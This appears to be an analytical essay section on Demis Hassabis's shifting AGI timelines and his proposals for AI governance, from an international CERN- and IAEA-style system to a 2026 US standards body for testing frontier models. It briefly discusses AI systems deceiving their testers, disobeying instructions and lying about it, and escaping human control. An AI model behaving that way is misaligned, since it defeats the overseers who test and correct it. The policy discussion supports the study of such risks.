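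There is little evidence that the prize made his forecasts bolder. In May 2023, Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*, reported his view that AI might match human intelligence before long, which was at least as bold as anything he said in 2025. The first range he gave Kantrowitz after the prize was the shortest of the year, and by April he had moved back to a later one. His central date stayed near 2030, in line with the 20-year project. After October 2024, he mostly changed how he expressed the estimate.

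In the same months, AI companies released reasoning models and Google's Gemini improved quickly, which could also explain this change. According to Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030*, Hassabis thought the reasoning models' approach might already be part of one of the breakthroughs he was waiting for. Fridman told him in July 2025 that Google had been losing to its competitors a year earlier and was now winning.

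Google had become more comfortable with the subject. One of the Hard Fork hosts recalled that its researchers used to treat AGI as a slightly embarrassing interest of "Demis and his DeepMind people in London", but senior executives now discussed it openly. Competitors were also giving short timelines, and interviewers wanted his response to them. Any of these is a more likely cause than his Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which Hassabis never connected to his timeline.

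### Other forecasts, and the exchange with Brin

Hassabis generally gave later dates than the people interviewers compared him with. Patel told him in 2024 that Shane Legg, Hassabis's co-founder, had named 2028 as the most likely year and perhaps also as his median. In April 2025 Perrigo told him that Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during Donald Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought it could come as early as 2026, to which Hassabis replied, "Ultra-short, right?"

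These forecasts are not directly comparable. Legg gave the date he thought most likely for AGI, Altman gave a date by which he expected it, and Amodei gave the earliest date he considered possible. Hassabis might have agreed that 2026 was possible while thinking it very unlikely.

At Google I/O, Kantrowitz asked both Hassabis and Sergey Brin whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. Brin said before, and Hassabis said "just after". Brin joked that he only had to ask for AGI, whereas Hassabis had to deliver it.

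Someone then joked about "sandbagging", which here means giving a deliberately late estimate in order to beat it. The Singju Post's transcript attributes the line "Stop sandbagging" to Hassabis. VentureBeat attributes the joke to Brin, and so did one of the Hard Fork hosts, who told Hassabis that Brin had "actually accused" him of it. Hassabis did not correct the host. The remark makes more sense coming from Brin, so the transcript probably has the wrong speaker, unless Hassabis was imitating what his boss might say.

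The host asked why two men with access to the same information had reached different conclusions. Hassabis replied that there was not much difference between just before and just after 2030. He also said that two, five and ten years were all short compared with the scale of the change, though he hoped for the longer end because it would leave more time for international cooperation. The joke had a point, since an executive who will have to deliver something has a reason to name a later date. But Hassabis also had a reason to sound optimistic, because Google was promoting its AI products that week.

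### His forecasts in 2026

Hassabis began 2026 with much the same view. In January he told Kantrowitz at Davos that AGI was still one or two breakthroughs away.

Hassabis ended Google's I/O presentation in May by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". The singularity usually means the point when technology starts advancing too fast for people to predict what follows. He told Semafor that Google had debated the line, that he wanted to be "authentic" about what he was thinking, and that he took the word to mean "the era that we're in". He was more candid with Axios, saying in *DeepMind CEO* that his language was "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. The phrase is therefore poor evidence of a new timeline.

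In that interview, he told Axios that he still expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 was possible. He said he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical path, because AI agents were beginning to work. Coding agents were making engineers much more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement", but he did not think AI systems were yet improving on their own.

By October the change was larger. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he told WSJ Magazine he expects AGI in two to three years, down from three to five earlier in 2026. That puts it between October 2028 and October 2029. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives the same years from the same interview. Kanchwala notes that other outlets reported longer estimates from early 2026, so it is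 unclear how quickly his estimate changed.

Hassabis may have made his standard slightly easier in the meantime. Kanchwala describes a version of the Einstein test in which the system learns from everything known up to 1911, instead of 1900, and has to derive only general relativity. It would start with special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. The test is still very demanding, and the easier version does not explain much of the change in Hassabis's forecast.

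The new range ends more than a year before the earliest date implied by his December 2025 remarks. In May 2025 he had described his timeline as consistent since 2010, but now he said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

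## The international oversight he called for

Hassabis worries most about two dangers from AI, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means anyone from a lone criminal to a hostile government using AI to do harm. He told Perrigo in April 2025 that a system able to find cures could also find toxins. Loss of control means AI systems getting around the limits people set for them as they become more autonomous and start to improve themselves. He told Fridman that the two dangers "operate over different timescales" but are equally important.

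Misuse and loss of control need different safeguards. Restricting access to a model helps against misuse, but it does nothing about a system that its developer can't control. Hassabis suggested to Fridman that AI could give early warning of attempts to make biological or nuclear weapons, but said this would work only if the AI itself was reliable. Failing to solve the control problem would therefore weaken the defences against misuse too.

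### P(doom) and cautious optimism

When Fridman asked for his p(doom), Hassabis said he didn't have a number, because giving one would imply precision that nobody has. He said only that the risk was "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript.

In the same conversation he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, though its timing is also very uncertain. He has some reason to treat the two questions differently, since he can base a date on years of measurable progress, while nobody has seen how human-level AI turns out. But he could have given a wide range for the risk. "Non-negligible" could mean 1% or 30%, which might justify very different policies.

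Hassabis argued that nobody knows how capable AI will become, how fast it will improve or how easy it will be to control. He said it could cure diseases and end scarcity, or it could destroy civilisation. He concluded from this uncertainty that the only rational approach was "cautious optimism", which means continuing to build AI while doing much more research on the risks. He thought the world probably needed ten times as much of that research, though he gave no baseline. He told Perrigo that winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, disagreed about the danger. He took this as evidence that nobody understood it well enough to measure it.

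These premises support the extra research, but they don't show that companies should keep building in the meantime. Someone who wanted to halt development could argue from the same uncertainty and stakes. Hassabis also needs to show that waiting would mean giving up too much, or that it would achieve nothing because others would keep building.

If AI were delayed, people would die of diseases it might have cured. Hassabis also told Fridman that he would be very worried about climate change, ageing and resources if AI weren't coming. But humanity could still benefit from AI after a delay, whereas it couldn't recover from its own destruction. If, to use hypothetical figures, a ten-year delay would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, many people would accept ten years of slower medical progress. It is hard to tell whether Hassabis would, since he won't give even rough figures.

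His later remarks weaken the argument that a delay would hold back too many benefits. At Stanford in May 2026, in an interview that McDowell published, he said that with a magic wand he would have had scientists build AGI slowly in a shared research facility. It might have arrived ten years later, but specialised systems like AlphaFold would have delivered benefits along the way. His case for continuing therefore depends mainly on competition, because without some form of coordination, the other laboratories would carry on if one stopped.

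### What he proposed

Hassabis proposed several kinds of oversight in 2024 and 2025, which would require different groups to agree.

| Date | Occasion | Proposal | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Patel | A consensus on how to use AI, ideally at UN level | Most governments |
| August 2024 | Fry | Updated rules for fields such as health and transport, with tests for dangerous capabilities | Each government separately |
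| Early 2025 | Public remarks | A research centre like CERN, a monitor like the International Atomic Energy Agency and a forum like the UN | Governments and the leading laboratories |
| April 2025 | Perrigo | International standards for how developers design AI systems, what goals they give them and how people use them | Countries that build or use AI |
| July 2025 | Lex Fridman Podcast | Basic standards, and a CERN-like project for the last steps to AGI | At least the US and China |

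Hassabis told Patel that AI was too important for one company, or even one industry, to govern. He wanted governments, universities and civil society to help decide what to use it for, and praised the UK's 2023 AI safety summit for starting an international discussion. A UN-level consensus would give such decisions legitimacy but would not by itself stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

In August 2024 he gave governments more practical advice. He told Fry that rules written five years earlier would have covered a different technology. He would first update existing rules in fields like health and transport, as governments had done for the internet and mobile phones. Meanwhile, he said, officials should learn to test the most advanced models, and perhaps start regulating them in a couple of years. This approach would cover an AI system that diagnoses patients, but it would leave a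 gap for general models, which become dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for them.

The tests were meant to help fill that gap. Hassabis put deception first, because a model that can deceive its testers could pass all the other tests. He also wanted tests for whether a model can act on its own and copy itself. When Patel asked what would make him stop training the next Gemini model, he said one reason would be if the model did something its developers had told it not to do and then lied about it. Ideally, he said, they would pause until they understood why.

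His early 2025 proposal was his most ambitious because it combined three institutions. The first was a "CERN for AI", where the world's best researchers would work together on the final steps to AGI. European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. According to Chatham House, the British policy institute, CERN has mainly provided extremely expensive equipment, above all the Large Hadron Collider, and has concentrated on fundamental science rather than technical standards.

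A centre like CERN would give its members less reason to race each other, but it would have no power over anyone who did not join. Hassabis therefore added a body to monitor AI projects for danger, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The UN-like forum would let many countries decide how to use AGI and share its benefits.

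The comparisons with CERN and the IAEA both have weaknesses. When governments founded CERN, no company was making money from particle physics, whereas private companies own most of the computers needed to train advanced AI. Google would have to give up its lead for the plan to work. The IAEA's inspectors can measure uranium, but anyone with a copy of an AI model can make another in minutes. AI inspectors would probably have to monitor chips and data centres instead, which would become harder if researchers learned to train powerful models with less computing power.

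### Stockholm and after

On 7 December 2024, the day before his Nobel lecture, Hassabis spoke at a press conference in Stockholm with Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had shared that year's physics prize. Dawn reported that both men insisted on strong regulation, but Hassabis's recommendation was fairly mild. He wanted "fast and nimble regulations" that built on existing rules for healthcare and transport and adapted as the technology changed. He had told Fry almost exactly the same thing in August. Hinton was blunter, saying that he wished he had thought about safety earlier and that governments were unwilling to regulate their own use of autonomous weapons.

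Three weeks before Stockholm, Fortune (2024) published an article by Hassabis and his Google colleague James Manyika that called for "a regulatory framework that fosters innovation". This call was also no stronger than his earlier position.

Hassabis held most of his main ideas before the prize, including international cooperation, a role for the UN and tests for deception. The CERN proposal was also older, since he told Fry in August 2024 that he *still* thought it was the best path for the last few years before AGI. In 2025 he raised international standards more often and more specifically, naming the US and China and adding an inspectorate. The prize gave him a larger audience, but he also had new reasons to raise the subject, including a summit in Paris and his belief that AGI was five to ten years away.

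At that summit, in February 2025, he told Axios that rules for AI had to be international, "otherwise you'll get nations competing". He had no specific plan for achieving this, and thought the world's record on climate change "doesn't bode well". The US and UK refused to sign the summit's declaration. In June he told a London audience that international cooperation was essential but looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'* (2025). He also called there for "smart, adaptable regulation", according to ABS-CBN's article of the same title.

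In 2025 his ideas became more detailed, but he became less hopeful of achieving them. He described the institutions he wanted but did not explain how to persuade a reluctant government to join, or what would happen to a country that broke the rules.

### Calling for cooperation while racing

Hassabis argued for slower, cooperative development while running one of the fastest laboratories, and he defends this by saying that no company can slow the race alone. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would support a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He replied, "I think so," as quoted in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

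The same week, he shared a stage with Anthropic's Dario Amodei in a discussion transcribed by Gee (2026) in *Letters #314/315*. Hassabis said it was vital that countries agree on something like minimum safety standards for deployment. He thought a slightly slower pace than even he predicted might be good, but said it would take coordination. Amodei also wanted more time, but said an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce because rival countries were building the same technology. He preferred to gain time by no longer selling them chips. The moderator told them that a CERN-like organisation was "a million years from where we are in the real world".

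At Stanford, Hassabis described the laboratories as caught in a prisoners' dilemma, in which any company that takes longer to make a model safe loses ground to one that doesn't. In a true prisoners' dilemma, though, each laboratory would do better by racing no matter what the others did, so it would keep going even if it knew that all its rivals had stopped.

His answer to Chang instead describes what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each player would rather stop as long as the others do too. Such players mainly need proof that the others have stopped, whereas players in a prisoners' dilemma need penalties to make them stop. If the other laboratory leaders feel as Hassabis does, an inspectorate that could provide this proof would be the most useful part of his 2025 plan.

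Wanting a treaty is consistent with competing until there is one, but any lab could say that, including one with no intention of slowing down. Google's record on its own commitments is better evidence of how it behaves under pressure.

### Google's promises

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a promise that nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. Google later dropped its pledge against weapons work. Perrigo reported that by April 2025 the company was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to militaries, including those of the US and Israel. Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised to pursue AGI.

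Hassabis said no. He said the world had become much more dangerous and people could no longer assume democratic values would win. He added that anyone could now use good open models, such as China's DeepSeek, for any purpose. Google would focus on specialised work like defending against cyberattacks and biological threats, which he considered a moral duty. He said "nothing's changed about our principles", since the benefits still had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

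This last claim is hard to accept, because a promise never to do something is stricter than a promise to weigh the benefits and harms. Google can't keep ordinary AI away from armies now that open models have spread, but that doesn't justify selling armies its best systems. His examples were defensive, and Google could have done such work while refusing to help build weapons.

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned safety reports. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other companies had promised to report publicly on what their models could do and what risks they posed. On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free, without publishing the results of its safety tests. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported the omission two weeks later. Detailed results did not appear until more than a month after the release.

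On 29 August a group of British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise. The *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), organised by the activist group PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, lists 63 of them. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) gives the number as 60. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, warned of "a dangerous race" if companies treated such commitments as optional.

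In April, Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the company considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline by PauseAI. That is a weak defence, because the danger depends on what a model can do and who can use it, whatever its maker calls it. The delay shows that a voluntary commitment may not hold when a company is rushing to release a product, though it does not show that Google skipped the tests or that the model was unsafe.

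### Open models

Hassabis supports open science, and Google gave away AlphaFold's predictions, but he is more cautious about openly releasing powerful general models. In 2024 he told Patel that he had not heard a convincing answer from supporters of open models on how to stop bad actors from using them. He told Fridman much the same in 2025.

A company can cut off a customer who misuses a model on its own servers, but it can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. Hassabis suggested to Fry that laboratories might release only models about a year behind the best ones. That would give researchers time to find dangers and prepare defences. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous a year later unless those defences are ready.

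By July 2026 he was warning that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous hacking abilities and pose much graver biological and nuclear threats, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

### The plan he published in 2026

At Stanford that May, Hassabis said governments urgently needed to get involved, but ordinary regulation was too slow. He said rules written two years earlier would be "ancient history", and even leading scientists would not agree on a short list of checks. He wanted "smart regulation" that could adapt quickly, probably with advice from the leading laboratories. He also told Axios that a possible US executive order requiring tests before release would be a step in the right direction.

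In June the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call" and called for a more "systematic" approach. His concern was the improvised use of export controls to regulate models, which is separate from Amodei's proposal to restrict chips.

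In July he set out his alternative in an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposes a US Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision and gets its money from the industry. The plan would work as follows:

1. The Standards Body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class". Smaller models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.
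2. Laboratories would at first volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safety limits. They would update the tests often, and eventually develop secret ones so that companies could not train their models to pass.
4. Once the process had proved reliable, a model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the US, wherever it came from and whether it was open or closed.
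5. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

The plan is much more specific about enforcement than anything he proposed in 2024 or 2025, because a company that refused the tests would eventually lose access to the American market. It also fits his suggestion to Fry, almost two years earlier, to wait a couple of years before regulating advanced models. The main change is that in the essay he presented American rules as a starting point for international ones, whereas in Paris he had warned that national rules would leave countries competing.

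ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why China would follow an American standards body. Access to the US market would give a Chinese company some reason to comply, but a company could publish an open model abroad for anyone to download. China has called for a global AI body of its own.

The industry could also end up controlling its own regulator, because the companies would provide most of the money and help design the first tests. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board, which would help, but the body would still depend on the companies for funds.

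A bigger gap is that the tests would happen shortly before release. A laboratory could use a powerful model internally for months without submitting it, much as Google used AlphaEvolve in its data centres before announcing it. Loss of control could begin then, especially if the model was helping to build its successor. The power to coordinate a slowdown might address this danger, but only if the Standards Body knew what was happening inside the laboratories. The essay also says laboratories would "be encouraged" to publish model cards, the reports that accompany new models, with technical details. Encouragement may not achieve much, since Google was late with its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro despite a public promise.

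Hassabis wanted the Standards Body to start work before the end of 2026, and said the Trump administration's response had been "very positive". Meanwhile, the government was dealing with companies one at a time. OpenAI, hoping to avoid what had happened to Anthropic, agreed to limit its model GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. It released the model publicly in July after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department, Axios reported. Hassabis's plan would replace such negotiations with a standard process.

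His international proposals are further from being carried out. There is no CERN for AI, and no body like the IAEA inspects AI laboratories. The closest thing to the UN-level discussion he called for is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, but it cannot make binding rules.
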